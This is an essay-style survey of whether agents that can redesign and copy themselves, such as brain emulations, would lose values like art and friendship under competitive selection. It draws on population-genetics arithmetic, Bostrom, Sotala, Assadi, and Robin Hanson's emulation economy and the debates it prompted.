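# Would agents that redesign themselves to compete lose the values that weak selection protects?

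## Slack in selection and how self-redesign could remove it

In natural selection, types of organism that survive and reproduce better than their rivals become a larger share of the population. Similar reasoning applies to firms that compete for customers, and to artificial minds that compete for work and for hardware to run on. Selection is imperfect in all these cases because chance, spare resources and the slowness of the process let features persist that do nothing for success. These may include many things people value, such as music or idle conversation. For more than two decades, philosophers, economists and AI researchers have asked what would happen to such features if competitors could redesign themselves by inspecting their own abilities and motives and changing whatever held them back.

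### Fitness, selection, drift and slack

Imagine a country with 500 small bakeries. Some keep a garden behind the shop, where the owner grows roses and the staff eat lunch. The garden brings in no customers. A bakery that has paved its yard spends the garden money on ovens instead, and its sales grow 1% more each year than those of a bakery with a garden.

*Fitness* is how well a type of agent keeps or increases its share of a population or of its resources. Bakeries with paved yards are slightly fitter, because their share of the bread trade tends to rise. *Selection* is the change in a population that occurs because some types survive longer, copy themselves faster or gain resources faster than others. (This is a little wider than the usual biological meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* covers only differences in reproduction, whereas a bakery can increase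 its share by growing.) *Drift* is change caused by chance rather than by differences in fitness, as when a fire destroys three bakeries that happened to have gardens, or a new railway station doubles the custom of two others. *Slack* is the room that imperfect selection leaves for traits and activities that do not raise fitness, and it allows the garden to survive.

The roses are a *non-fitness value*, something an agent cares about for its own sake, whether or not it helps the agent compete. The owner does not grow them to sell bread, but if they start to attract customers, the garden will pay for itself and no longer depend on slack, even though the owner's reasons for keeping it have not changed.

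Humans have a good deal of slack, mostly because selection lags behind changes in technology and society. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, points out that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would probably do best to donate to sperm banks as often as he could, and that hardly anyone wants this. People inherited desires for sex and for raising children, which produced plenty of descendants before contraception existed and produce far fewer now. Bostrom expects that selection would eventually catch up if technology and society stayed as they are, perhaps by favoring a direct desire for offspring or an instinctive dislike of birth control.

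### How long selection takes

The time that a costly trait can last depends on how costly it is. Give the less fit type a fitness of 1 and the fitter type a fitness of 1 + *s*, where *s* is the size of the advantage. If the fitter type now has a share *p* of the population, its share after one generation is

*p*′ = (1 + *s*)*p* / (1 + *sp*)

The divisor is there only to make the shares add up to one. It drops out if one follows the odds, meaning the fitter type's share divided by everyone else's:

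*p*′/(1 − *p*′) = (1 + *s*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

Each generation multiplies the odds by 1 + *s*, so *t* generations multiply them by (1 + *s*)<sup>*t*</sup>. *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* (Chevin, 2010) describes the same pattern in microbes, where the ratio of two competing genotypes grows exponentially as long as the advantage stays constant.

For a type to go from 1% of a population to 99%, its odds have to rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 99 × 99 = 9,801. With an advantage of 1% per generation, this takes ln 9,801 / ln 1.01, or about 924 generations. With an advantage of 0.01%, it takes about 92,000. The time in years depends on the length of a generation, which is roughly 25 years for people and one year for a bakery that reinvests its profits annually. Minds that reproduce by copying could be much quicker, since Bostrom suggests that their numbers might double in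 days or less.

| Advantage | Generations from 1% to 99% | At 25 years each | At one year each | At one day each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 188 | 4,700 years | 188 years | 6 months |
| 1% | 924 | 23,100 years | 924 years | 2.5 years |
| 0.01% | 91,900 | 2.3 million years | 91,900 years | 252 years |

Strong advantages in fast-breeding organisms do spread within a human lifetime. Hastings, Hardy and colleagues (2020), in *Incorporating genetic selection into individual‐based models of malaria and other infectious diseases*, cite estimates of 2% to 12% per generation for drug resistance in malaria parasites, and assume six generations a year. At 5%, the full spread would take about 31 years. A rose garden that costs a bakery 1% is much safer, because selection would need about nine centuries to remove it, and few bakeries or bread markets stay the same for that long.

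The formula assumes a constant advantage, but advantages often change. Once most bakeries have paved their yards, the few remaining gardens may become an attraction, which would shrink or reverse the advantage of paving. The formula also describes shares, not absolute numbers. Bostrom notes that an "outcompeted" type may either lose its resources and die out or survive undiminished as an ever smaller part of a growing whole. He counts the second outcome as a disaster too, because the fitter agents would use up resources that could have gone to better purposes.

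As a rough rule, chance outweighs selection once an advantage, *s*, falls below one divided by the number of competitors. Weinreich, Sgouros and colleagues (2026) note in *Wanted* that selection can reliably act on smaller differences in larger populations. Among 500 bakeries the threshold is about 0.2%, so a garden that costs 1% is exposed to selection but a flowerpot that costs 0.01% is not. The strength of drift depends on the effective population size, which Hastings and colleagues stress is far below the head count in natural populations because a few individuals leave most of the descendants. If most of a trillion copied minds came from a few hundred successful originals, drift could matter a good deal more than the total suggests.

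Selection can remove slack even when no one redesigns anything. *Technology will destroy human nature* (Sotala, 2012) describes a 1960s experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman gave a strand of viral RNA all the raw materials it needed for copying and repeatedly moved the copies to fresh dishes. Shorter strands copied faster, so the RNA lost most of its length, including the parts it had needed to live as a virus. Blind selection was enough to remove these parts because the extra length slowed copying and the generations were short.

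### What self-redesign could change

*Self-redesign* is an agent's deliberate change of its own abilities, motives or structure, or those of its copies and successors. Firms already practise a weak form of it. An owner who reads the accounts can pave over the firm's garden to save money, but cannot decide to stop missing it. An *emulation*, a working copy of a particular human brain that runs on a computer, might be able to remove that desire too, and so might other kinds of artificial mind. This ability would change how selection works in three ways.

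First, improvement would no longer have to wait for luck. Evolution relies on *blind variation*, in which new variants arise whether or not they will be useful. Even the useful ones usually vanish. Hastings and colleagues put the chance that a new mutation with a 5% advantage dies out by accident at between 90% and 99%, so it may have to arise ten to a hundred times before it takes hold. In *directed variation*, someone proposes variants because they expect them to be improvements. An agent that sees one succeed can keep it, and rivals can copy it. The 924 generations in the table are how long one type takes to crowd out another, but no crowding out is necessary if garden owners read about paving in a trade magazine and order the concrete.

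Self-redesign could also remove inefficiencies too small for selection to remove. Lynch and Menor (2025), in *The divergence of mean phenotypes under persistent Gaussian selection*, simulated populations under constant selection towards the best value of a trait and found that the population averages kept wandering around that value. In the simplest case, with many genes involved, a population had to be four times as large to halve its typical distance from the optimum. An engineer isn't limited by population size in this way, because an engineer can repeat a measurement. If a program's output varies by about 1% from one run to the next, about 180,000 runs of each version would detect a 0.01% improvement at three standard errors, and software may finish those runs in an afternoon. But such a test covers only what the tester thought to measure. A change that raises output now may lower the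 chance of surviving the next decade, and selection does act on survival, though slowly.

The remaining change is in timing. Selection works through differences in success that have already occurred, whereas an agent with foresight can respond to competition before it arrives. A baker who hears that a chain of shops without gardens will open next spring may pave over the garden this winter. Bostrom makes the same point about whole societies. Those that expected to lose ground because of their enjoyments might cut back on them before any rival overtook them, and a change that would otherwise take a very long time could happen at once. Bakers who believed that competition would eliminate gardens might pave over their own even if the belief were false.

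How much of this protection would disappear depends on how well agents can predict which changes will help them. An agent that poorly understands its own workings is not much better off than one that changes itself at random, and it may do itself more damage.

### Redesign for winning and redesign for values

It is still unclear what agents would use this ability for. A baker with complete control over their own mind could delete their love of roses to compete better, or could reduce their need for sleep, bake more in the extra hours and spend the proceeds on a larger garden. The technique might be the same in both cases. It directly threatens non-fitness values only when the agent aims to win or misjudges the consequences.

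Agents that redesign themselves to get what they want can become less fit. Sotala imagines people who keep adjusting their brains to feel a little better until they are permanently content, do almost nothing, and are hopeless at competing. So the ability to redesign oneself does not by itself turn everyone into a fitness-maximizer. The worry also requires that agents who redesign themselves to win gain ground on those who do not, which is ordinary selection acting on agents better designed to compete. Fear can also lead agents to put competition ahead of their other values. An agent that loves its garden may give it up temporarily to avoid losing everything, and may then never find it safe to replant.

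The kind of slack that the redesign removes also matters. *Useful slack* is spare capacity that lowers output now but raises long-run fitness, such as a second oven kept in case the first one breaks, or the research laboratories that monopolies could afford, which Alexander (2020) discusses in *Studies On Slack*. *Idle slack* is inefficiency that helps nobody compete and lasts only because selection has not removed it, such as an oven that burns all night because nobody checks the gas bill. An agent bent on winning would want to keep useful slack and remove idle slack, provided that it could tell them apart.

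"Idle" here describes slack's effect on competition, not its worth. The rose garden is idle slack if it does nothing for the bakery, however much it means to the people who sit in it. If it makes staff stay longer in their jobs, so that the bakery saves on hiring, it may be useful slack. Much of the disagreement about self-redesign is over whether the things people value are more like idle slack or useful slack.

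### Four views

On the bleakest view, agents that redesigned themselves to compete would keep nothing but work. Bostrom says nobody can rule this out, while Sotala expects something like it. The economist Robin Hanson describes an economy of emulations with fierce competition and near-subsistence wages, and argues that life in it would be harsh but still worth living. Beren (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, argues that competition itself produced values such as friendship and fairness, because groups that cooperate defeat those that do not, and that slack mostly lets agents drift towards things nobody wants. A fourth view is that self-redesign would let agents keep their values, because an agent that can foresee the danger can protect its aims against change, compete as hard as anyone and later use its winnings for what it cares about.

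These views differ first on whether good values are inherently at a disadvantage against other value systems, a question Carlsmith (2025) raises in a talk on whether goodness can compete. If they are not, even perfect selection would not favor removing them. But a sufficiently capable agent might not need these values at all. Friendship helps people cooperate, but an agent with enough computing power might work out case by case when cooperation is beneficial, without feeling any friendship. Beren, who otherwise trusts competition, accepts that such agents would not have values in the moral philosopher's sense.

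The fourth view depends on whether an agent's aims can survive many rounds of redesign, and on how many resources it takes to ensure that they do. If rivals that don't take this care grow faster, selection will also act against caution. The speed and reliability of redesign matter for every view, because fast but unreliable changes might destroy useful slack as readily as idle slack.

Another question is whether anyone could change the terms of the competition politically. A town that subsidized rose gardens would lose business to the next town, and Bostrom argues that the same holds for any power with outside rivals. He thinks only a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could protect such things permanently. Sotala doubts that any attempt to create one would succeed.

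## The case that self-redesigning competitors would keep nothing but work

The pessimists' case begins with a doubt about progress. Life on Earth has gone from single cells to creatures that tell jokes and write music, but Bostrom gives two reasons to distrust what he calls the Panglossian view, that further evolution will bring more of the same. The first is that the record is a biased sample. If life died out on 99.9% of inhabited planets before observers evolved, every observer would live on the other 0.1% and see a long run of success in their planet's past. The second is that a trend can stop even if it was once inevitable.

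These are only reasons for not feeling safe. Bostrom also describes how things could go wrong, and his reasoning comes down to five premises:

1. People today do not live as selection would have them live. Their desires fit an older environment, and selection has not caught up.
2. Minds that can copy themselves would escape the limits that now keep population growth below economic growth. Incomes would fall towards subsistence, leaving little to spare.
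3. Play, art, friendship and perhaps consciousness evolved because they once helped their owners compete. They may not help in a world of copied and rebuilt minds.
4. Some agents would give these things up if doing so helped them multiply.
5. Unless someone controls the terms of competition, those agents would take a growing share of the world's resources.

If all five hold, the things people value disappear or become a negligible part of a world that may otherwise be rich, complex and inventive.

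### From copying to subsistence

The evidence that people don't behave in the ways selection favors comes mostly from birth rates, which also differ considerably between groups. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that rejects birth control, whose women had nine children on average. He also cites a study in which women with a university education had 35% lower reproductive fitness than women with less than seven years of schooling. Both genetic and cultural selection can act on such differences, but they act slowly because a couple can have only about one child a year and the child takes about fifteen years to mature.

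A copied mind is an adult from the start, so a population of emulations can grow quickly. Income per head falls whenever the population grows faster than the economy. Suppose emulations double in number every 10 days and their economy doubles every 30 days, far faster than any economy in history has grown. Income per head then halves every 15 days. A population that began with a thousand times subsistence income would fall to subsistence in about five months.

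Settling other planets would not help for long. Even if civilization spread in all directions at the speed of light, its resources would grow roughly with the square of time, and a population that keeps doubling would eventually outgrow them. A state that guaranteed every emulation a minimum income while allowing unrestricted copying would soon go bankrupt.

The arithmetic is sound, and Hanson's emulation economy starts from the same point. But the argument assumes that such minds will exist and that nobody limits copying. A law requiring a license for each new copy would stop the fall in incomes if someone could enforce it everywhere.

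### Two ways to lose what matters

Poverty alone would not destroy what people value, since very poor people also sing, joke and fall in love. Bostrom therefore adds two scenarios in which what people value becomes a handicap.

In the first, emulations gradually hand over their thinking to specialized modules. An emulation that needs its accounts done rents an arithmetic module instead of maintaining its own skill. It does the same for language, and later hires a module that reads its goals, makes its personal decisions and manages its affairs. Modules built to a common standard can work with more partners and earn more, which creates pressure to standardize. An emulation that insists on doing its own thinking may enjoy it as a hobby, but it falls behind its competitors.

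Eventually there may be no whole minds left, only modules trading services with one another. Bostrom compares such networks to companies and states, which most people value only for the sake of the conscious people in them. If nothing in the network were conscious, he says, the society would in a sense be uninhabited. (Whether capable systems could do without consciousness is a separate dispute.)

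This scenario depends directly on self-redesign. Each step is a purchase a sensible agent might make for its own convenience, so the scenario requires no mutations and, at first, no agents determined to win. Through a series of such purchases, an agent could stop being itself without deciding to.

Bostrom suggests that the need for modules to fit together might prevent this. An arithmetic module may have to fit the language module, and both may have to fit the module that makes decisions. The most efficient unit could then be about the size of a human mind. Economists study a similar problem in the theory of the firm. A bakery could buy in its dough, bookkeeping and deliveries, but arranging and checking every purchase takes time and money, so most bakeries do some of this work themselves. Bostrom cites this literature but draws no conclusion from it. He doubts that units the size of a human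 mind would be the most efficient for computers, because human minds may be the best design only for human brains. Computers can copy modules at will and send far more data between them, which may favor quite different designs.

In the other scenario, which Bostrom calls "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers remain conscious but have nothing to enjoy. People love, play, dance, cook and talk philosophy because these inclinations were useful to their ancestors. The most successful minds of the future might instead work without a break at something dull, such as improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Bostrom says only that this would "perhaps" happen. He gives no evidence that monotonous work would be the most competitive, but argues that nobody has shown the opposite.

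### Why showing off might not save art

Slow selection cannot explain all behavior that looks useless, because people already danced and decorated themselves in the Stone Age, when they were much better adapted to their surroundings. A common explanation is that such behavior is a costly signal. Only a healthy peacock can carry a large tail, so the tail is hard to fake, and peahens have evolved to prefer it. Poetry and parties may advertise intelligence, wealth or good allies in the same way. If so, they might survive among emulations, who would also need to prove their worth to one another.

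Bostrom doubts this for three reasons. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and minds that reproduce by copying need no mates. Better ways of proving one's qualities may also emerge. Banks already trust account statements more than expensive watches as proof of wealth, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would make most showing off pointless. Finally, a costly signal may not be worth having. Chiefs of the Kwakiutl, a people of the American Northwest, for example, competed by publicly destroying large amounts of their own wealth.

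The argument about auditors is the most important of these because it would apply to every kind of display. But it assumes that outsiders can read the agents' minds. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi warns that future AI systems built like today's neural networks might understand and control their own code little better than people understand and control their brains. Auditors could not easily inspect such minds, so display might remain useful. The same opacity would make deliberate self-redesign harder, which also weakens the pessimists' case.

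### Losing ground and giving up early

If the agents who only work do gain ground, the fate of the others depends largely on whether they can keep their property. Take two emulations that start equally rich and earn 10% a year. One reinvests everything. The other spends a fifth of its income on music, so its wealth grows by 8% a year. After a century the music lover is about 2,200 times richer than it began, but its share of their combined wealth has fallen from 50% to 14%. After five centuries its share is about 0.01%.

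This is the milder way of being outcompeted, since the music lover keeps everything it owned. But resources that nobody owns yet, especially those in space, would go to the agents that expand fastest. Bostrom also doubts that the music lover could keep its wealth indefinitely, since much stronger neighbors could seize it or lobby for laws that favor them.

Apart from theft, Bostrom sees two obstacles to keeping joyful minds in existence by paying for them, as people now pay for concerts. First, some music lovers, or their successors, will lose interest in music over time, and the number of music lovers will keep falling unless as many workaholics take it up. Second, the survival of joyful minds is a public good. A million people may all want it, but no single contribution makes a noticeable difference, so each of them spends the money on something else.

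Bostrom also considers a more hopeful outcome. If competition turned into open conflict, the fighting would probably be between shifting alliances that mixed joyful and joyless agents. Agents that could permanently bind themselves to an alliance might bargain for its protection, and those on the winning side would then be safe for good. He regards this as a wasteful and dangerous way to reach safety, but it means that the less efficient type does not always die out, whereas among plants it might.

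Bostrom's argument comes closest to deliberate redesign when he says that agents may give up their enjoyments as soon as they foresee defeat. Foreseeing defeat gives an agent a reason to do this only if it saves something else the agent cares about. A baker who loves roses and is certain to go bankrupt whether or not the garden is paved over should enjoy the roses while they last. Paving makes sense if it keeps the bakery in the family, or if the baker hopes to replant one day. Bostrom notes that survivors of a long struggle might either lose their old inclinations or keep them permanently suppressed. An agent that has only suppressed its love of music could return to it if the pressure eased, while one that has deleted that love would have no wish to.

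### Constraints and the shrinking RNA

Sotala's argument is more general, and its conclusion is darker. Fish that move into lightless caves lose their sight within a few thousand years because eyes use energy and no longer help. Sotala thinks human nature depends on its surroundings in much the same way. People tell stories, enjoy company and live as separate individuals partly because they cannot join their brains together, rewrite their desires, copy their best workers or hand their thinking over to machines. Each of these limits helps keep human minds within a small part of the range of possible minds. Technology may remove the limits one after another, and anyone who refuses to use the new freedom will have to compete with those who do. To Sotala, it seems inevitable that minds few people would recognize as human will eventually take over.

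The model for this argument is Spiegelman's RNA, which lost most of its length when only fast copying counted. Popular accounts exaggerate the loss. Sotala gives a reduction from 4,500 bases to 220 in 74 generations, and the review *Viruses and Evolution* gives one from 4,217 to 218. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, reported a loss of 83% by the 74th transfer to a fresh tube. Levisohn and Spiegelman (1969), in *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules*, reported that 550 of 3,600 bases remained. The full genome actually has 4,217 bases, according to *The Three Faces of Riboviral Spontaneous Mutation*. If the figure of 550 is right, the RNA lost about 87% of its length and ended up two and a half times as long as the popular accounts say.

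Each transfer covered more than one generation. The experimenters moved 0.02 ml of a 0.25 ml mixture into the next tube each time, so the RNA had to increase 12.5-fold to regain its former amount. That takes between three and four doublings per transfer, or about 270 over the whole experiment.

The corrected story still supports Sotala on one point, because the RNA quickly lost its useless parts. After four transfers it could no longer produce infectious virus. By the end it produced new copies 15 times as fast as the original, partly because each copy was much shorter. *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* adds that the final RNA had lost all three of its genes but kept the stretch that the copying enzyme recognizes.

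That enzyme is also why the comparison with an economy fails. As *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* points out, the RNA did not copy itself. The experimenters supplied the enzyme and all the raw materials, and they cut the time allowed for copying from 20 minutes to 5 to keep up the pressure for speed. Outside the test tube, a virus that lost its genes would have died out. Emulations would have to earn the hardware they run on, so they could not drop every ability except copying.

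Levisohn and Spiegelman also found that different conditions produced different survivors. When they made one of the four building blocks scarce, they obtained two new variants that copied themselves 28% and 56% faster under scarcity than an earlier fast-copying variant. The better of the two was no shorter than the earlier one, so selection had stopped shortening the RNA and was improving it in other ways. Another variant became more resistant to a substance that interferes with copying. Sotala's claim therefore holds in a weaker form. Selection keeps what the environment rewards, which may include a good deal of complexity, but these experiments don't show whether a future economy would reward music.

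### What restrains competition now

Competition between people is seldom as extreme as in a test tube, because at least four things restrain it. The first is spare resources, which let a baker in a prosperous town afford roses. The second is the human body. Staff who work twenty hours a day burn the bread, so even a ruthless owner lets them sleep. The third is other people's wishes, because a bakery needs customers who like its bread and workers willing to stay. The fourth is coordination. A town can ban night baking, and a guild can expel members who cheat.

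Technology could weaken the first three directly. Free copying would use up the spare resources. Workers that need no sleep would remove the physical limit. Owners who no longer needed human workers would not have to please them, and people without wages would soon matter little as customers too. Technology could either strengthen or weaken coordination. Better communication and monitoring make agreements easier to reach and enforce, but new technology can also help people evade them, and a sufficiently powerful AI system could ignore them.

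Optimists reply that this picture underestimates people. Most are not completely selfish, they deal with the same neighbors repeatedly, and they can recognize a trap and escape it. Real markets are also less competitive than the textbook model of perfect competition, and rivals sometimes merge instead of ruining each other. Suppose all 500 bakers want to keep their gardens, but none wants to be the last one to keep theirs. They could sign a contract that fines anyone who paves and takes effect only once everyone has signed. Nobody risks anything by signing first, and once the contract takes effect, the fine makes paving unprofitable.

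Agreements of this kind exist, some without a court. Assadi describes the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who faced overfishing in the 1970s. They limited licenses, divided the water into numbered places, drew lots for the places and moved along one place each day. The fishers themselves watched for cheating.

This is a good answer to the claim that competition must always destroy what it can, but it is less convincing for minds that can copy themselves. The bakers' contract does not bind a 501st bakery that opens next year without a garden, and a single stubborn baker can hold up the agreement or demand payment for signing. In Alanya the fishers knew one another and could see who was in the wrong place. Copying could produce thousands of newcomers in a week, some designed to have no interest in the agreement, so the optimists would need a way to bind agents that do not yet exist.

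### Changes that nobody chose

Pessimists fear what Assadi calls an *evolutionary future*, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The main historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farming fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers usually won fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they replaced. Nobody could have decided the matter for humanity as a whole, because Stone Age people had no way to coordinate across the world.

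The example shows that competition can impose a way of life that makes people worse off, but not that it strips life down to work. Sotala's own list of things found in cultures all over the world includes music, dance and jokes, which survived the change to farming. However, farmers still had inherited human desires, which self-redesign might change.

Even the spread of farming had exceptions. The Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean remained hunter-gatherers because their islands were too far away for farmers to reach until ships improved, and some still live that way.

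Many practices that look like competitive handicaps also persist today. Assadi's example, which is open to dispute, is that many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. But this persistence is not very reassuring, for two reasons. Wealth is now far above subsistence, and it may not stay there if growth reaches a limit and the population catches up. Technology also changes too fast for practices suited to one period to spread before the next begins. If technical progress slowed, selection among institutions would have longer to work.

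Assadi names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between many powers, or a lasting advantage of defense over attack, which would let a group ignore its rivals as the Andaman Islanders did. If competition is certain to decide the future when all three are absent, an evolutionary future is at least as likely as their joint absence. If each condition has a 70% chance of being absent, given that the ones before it are absent, the probability that all three are absent is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. Assadi recommends no particular number, and an evolutionary future could turn out well, so this is not the probability of a world without music. Still, one needs a lot of confidence in at least one of the three conditions to dismiss the danger.

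Bostrom puts his hope in a singleton, a power with no outside rivals, because it could make joyful agents competitive inside its borders. For example, it could tax outsourcing and subsidize whole minds without banning useful machines. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance or even a shared, self-enforcing moral code, and it could leave most of life alone. But Bostrom admits that it might also become a permanent global tyranny, and he does not conclude that people should start building one now.

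### Which premises have support

Some of the five premises are much better supported than others. Birth rates show clearly that people do not maximize their fitness. We can only guess that some agents would give up leisure, or parts of their minds, to multiply, but it is a modest guess. A few such agents would be enough, because they could make many copies of themselves. If minds can copy themselves freely, the fall to subsistence follows from arithmetic, but nobody knows whether they will be able to.

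The claim that these agents would take over is more conditional. It holds if their advantage lasts and they compete with everyone else for the same resources. Alliances, secure property or a world government could each change the result. Bostrom himself points out that agents that only work might even benefit the others by adding to total resources.

The premise that matters most, that the things people value will stop being useful, has the weakest support. Bostrom shows that they could stop being useful, since they evolved under conditions that may not last, but he gives no examples of minds that became more productive by losing friendship or play. The historical and biological evidence does not provide any either, because early farmers kept their music and the RNA had no such activities to lose. The premise also covers many different things. Sport might become useless while curiosity stayed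 useful, and competition would then remove only some of what people value.

Bostrom claims only that we have no strong reason to believe or reject this premise, and that confidence in a good outcome is therefore unjustified. So far his case supports that conclusion. Sotala makes a stronger claim, that humanity will eventually vanish, which requires that nearly everything people value is a handicap once the old constraints are gone and that every attempt to control the competition fails.

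## Robin Hanson's emulation economy and the disputes about it

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, tries to describe how minds would live under such competition in more detail than Bostrom or Sotala does, including their cooling pipes and swear words. His workers are poor and busy but still recognizably human. He assumes that emulations, or *ems*, are cheap to make, and then applies standard results from economics and other sciences. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, quotes Hanson's estimate that the analysis will be useful for at least 30% of future situations if its key assumptions hold, and for at least 10% overall.

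### From cheap copies to near-subsistence wages

Suppose an emulated bookkeeper earns $50 an hour and its hardware costs $5 an hour to rent. A copy needs no training, because it starts with all the skills of the original. Anyone who runs a second copy makes $45 an hour, so people will keep adding copies. The copies compete for the same work and the same hardware, so wages fall and rents rise until wages are only slightly higher than rents.

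The copies could try to prevent this by refusing to work for less than $30. Hanson calls all the copies of one person a *clan*, and a clan that had a job to itself might succeed. If other clans can do the same job, the first to accept $29 gets the work. Hanson expects nearly all wages to be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once employers can choose among emulations of 1,000 people and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* points out that it matters a good deal whether wages are 50% or 1% above subsistence. A reply under the review, apparently from Hanson, suggests 10%.

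Low wages lead to long hours, because an emulation has to pay for its hardware while it sleeps and relaxes too. If an hour of work pays for two hours of hardware, it must work 12 hours in 24 to break even. If an hour of work pays for four, it needs only 6. Hanson expects about 12 hours a day as the emulation experiences them. (He takes a thousand times human speed as typical, so such a day would pass in under a minute and a half.)

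Employers can avoid paying for most of this rest by copying a fresh worker in the morning and deleting or retiring the copy in the evening. Hanson calls these copies *spurs*. He estimates that they cut costs by a factor of two or three, and expects them to do most of the work. Alexander imagines an emulation that spends every day on vacation while a thousand copies made that morning do a day's work and then disappear. About 99.9% of these emulations are working at any moment, but they all remember a life of leisure.

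Spurs also change which kinds of slack are useful. In a passage Alexander quotes, Hanson cites research finding that mental performance falls by about 0.1% per minute of work and recovers by 1% per minute of rest, so people need to rest for roughly a tenth of the working day. These breaks are useful slack for a human worker, but an employer who can replace a tired copy with a rested one may not need them on short tasks. Copying would then make the breaks idle slack without any redesign.

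### How much selection there is in choosing whom to copy

Most wages in this economy go to the 1,000 most productive clans, because an employer who can hire any number of copies of the best bookkeeper has little reason to pay the same for the second best. Hanson compares the members of these clans to Olympic gold medalists and heads of state. He expects them to be mostly married, religious, conscientious, agreeable and early risers, based on the traits that go with productivity today.

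Picking so few people from so many is strong selection. If a trait follows a normal distribution, the best of eight billion people is about 6.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the thousandth best about 5.2. A copy of the best person keeps the whole advantage, whereas a child would typically inherit only part of it. A population of emulations could therefore start six standard deviations from the human average, before anyone had modified any of them.

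Selecting for one trait also shifts traits correlated with it. Suppose love of leisure has a correlation of −0.3 with productivity. Someone 6.3 standard deviations above average in productivity will then typically be about 1.9 (0.3 × 6.3) standard deviations below average in love of leisure, lower than about 97% of people. If the correlation is zero, employers who select only for productivity will leave love of leisure unchanged.

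These figures are idealized, because real traits may not follow the bell curve so far from the middle and employers cannot measure them perfectly. If a test has a correlation of 0.7 with true ability, the person with the top score will typically be about 4.4 standard deviations above average in ability. This kind of selection can also find only minds that already exist, and even the person who cares least about leisure has many other human desires.

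A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, asked whether so few originals would be too narrow a base for an economy. A commenter, apparently Hanson, replied that a thousand people and a thousand ways to train and adjust them should be plenty. That would make a million kinds of worker, though they would all share the blind spots of the same thousand people.

### What happens if the adjustments are not slight

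Hanson assumes that brains will remain poorly understood. A company could run an emulation without knowing how it works, much as people copy programs they cannot read. The company would find some useful adjustments, perhaps similar to psychiatric drugs, but could not reorganize the mind. Bayesian Investor reports that Hanson allows for at most a doubling of IQ before returns diminish. The workers in *The Age of Em* therefore redesign themselves very little, which is a large part of why they remain human.

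Alexander doubts that the changes to emulated minds would stay small. Researchers could run controlled trials on thousands of copies of one person and restore from backup any that went mad. They could also apply a stimulant to a single brain region, with no body to harm. Hanson thinks emulations might suppress their sexual desires, and Alexander notes that a high enough dose of an existing antidepressant already does this. Worse, an employer who controlled a worker's reward system could make the worker want nothing but its current task. Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between a world of such workers and one with no people, where companies run by algorithms trade only with each other.

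Even small adjustments could be worth a lot when margins are thin. If an emulation earns 10% more than it costs to run, cutting its costs by 10% doubles its surplus.

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that Alexander has too little respect for how minds work. The parts of a mind evolved because they helped our ancestors compete, so repairing or repurposing them usually makes more sense than discarding them. Breaks seem to help even motivated workers. A wandering mind finds hidden problems, and workers who attend only to the immediate task often lose out to those who build relationships. Hanson adds that Alexander, a full-time psychiatrist who also writes long essays, would probably not get more done on drugs that stopped his mind from wandering.

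This is a good reply to crude changes, but researchers who ran many trials might learn to keep the useful wandering and remove the rest. They would also have plenty of time, because Hanson expects the age of emulations to last a year or two by the calendar, which is one or two thousand years for researchers running at a thousand times human speed. For the reply to hold, brains would have to stay hard to understand throughout that time. Hanson limits his own claim to the early part of the era and offers no long-term assurances.

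### Lives worth living, and the dream time

Hanson thinks most emulations would be glad to exist. They would be poor, but they need not suffer hunger, sickness or dirt, and they could spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings. He advises readers who dislike this future to consider it first from its typical residents' point of view.

Hanson also responds more broadly to Alexander's fear of competition in a post on Overcoming Bias. He points out that animals with brains have competed for at least half a billion years, and judges that their lives were on average worth living, as were those of the hundred billion humans so far. He accepts that values will change somewhat, and would not think it terrible if people came to communicate mostly by text and lost interest in music but enjoyed other arts. He also predicts that our descendants will eventually value reproduction directly, after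 which competition would no longer force their values to change.

Alexander admits that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to people who happily work eighteen hours a day. But he notes that the society in *Brave New World* also has full employment and enough food, and says he would defend his own values even if they are arbitrary. The emulations' own approval is weak evidence, since employers would choose people likely to approve. The historical record is also less reassuring than it looks, because the animals and people in it could not rewrite their own desires.

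Hanson does not expect present conditions to last. In *This is the Dream Time*, a post from 2009, he calculated that income doubling every century for a million years would grow by a factor of about 10<sup>3,000</sup>, while our galaxy has only about 10<sup>70</sup> atoms. So, like Bostrom, he expects most people to live near subsistence again unless some central power limits population growth. Until then, many of us are rich enough to act on beliefs and values that do not help us survive or reproduce. Hanson called this period of loose selection the *dream time*. He thought our distant descendants would find it strange and be "basically happy" without it.

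### When weak selection is itself the danger

Since 2024 Hanson has worried more about the dream time itself. Selection can act on whole cultures as well as on individuals. In a passage that a reader quotes on Overcoming Bias, he says that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones, and then to one culture that elites share worldwide. This leaves little variety for selection to act on. Health, wealth and peace also mean that cultures rarely die, while activists change them quickly for reasons mostly unrelated to whether they will last. The main remaining pressure is the difference in birth rates between groups, which takes centuries to have much effect.

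Hanson calls the result *cultural drift*. The changes resemble drift in biology because fitness does not guide them, though they are not random, since activists intend them. If all 500 bakeries copied the same fashions and none ever went bankrupt, they could all gradually adopt habits that ruined the trade, and no better-run bakery would be left to replace them.

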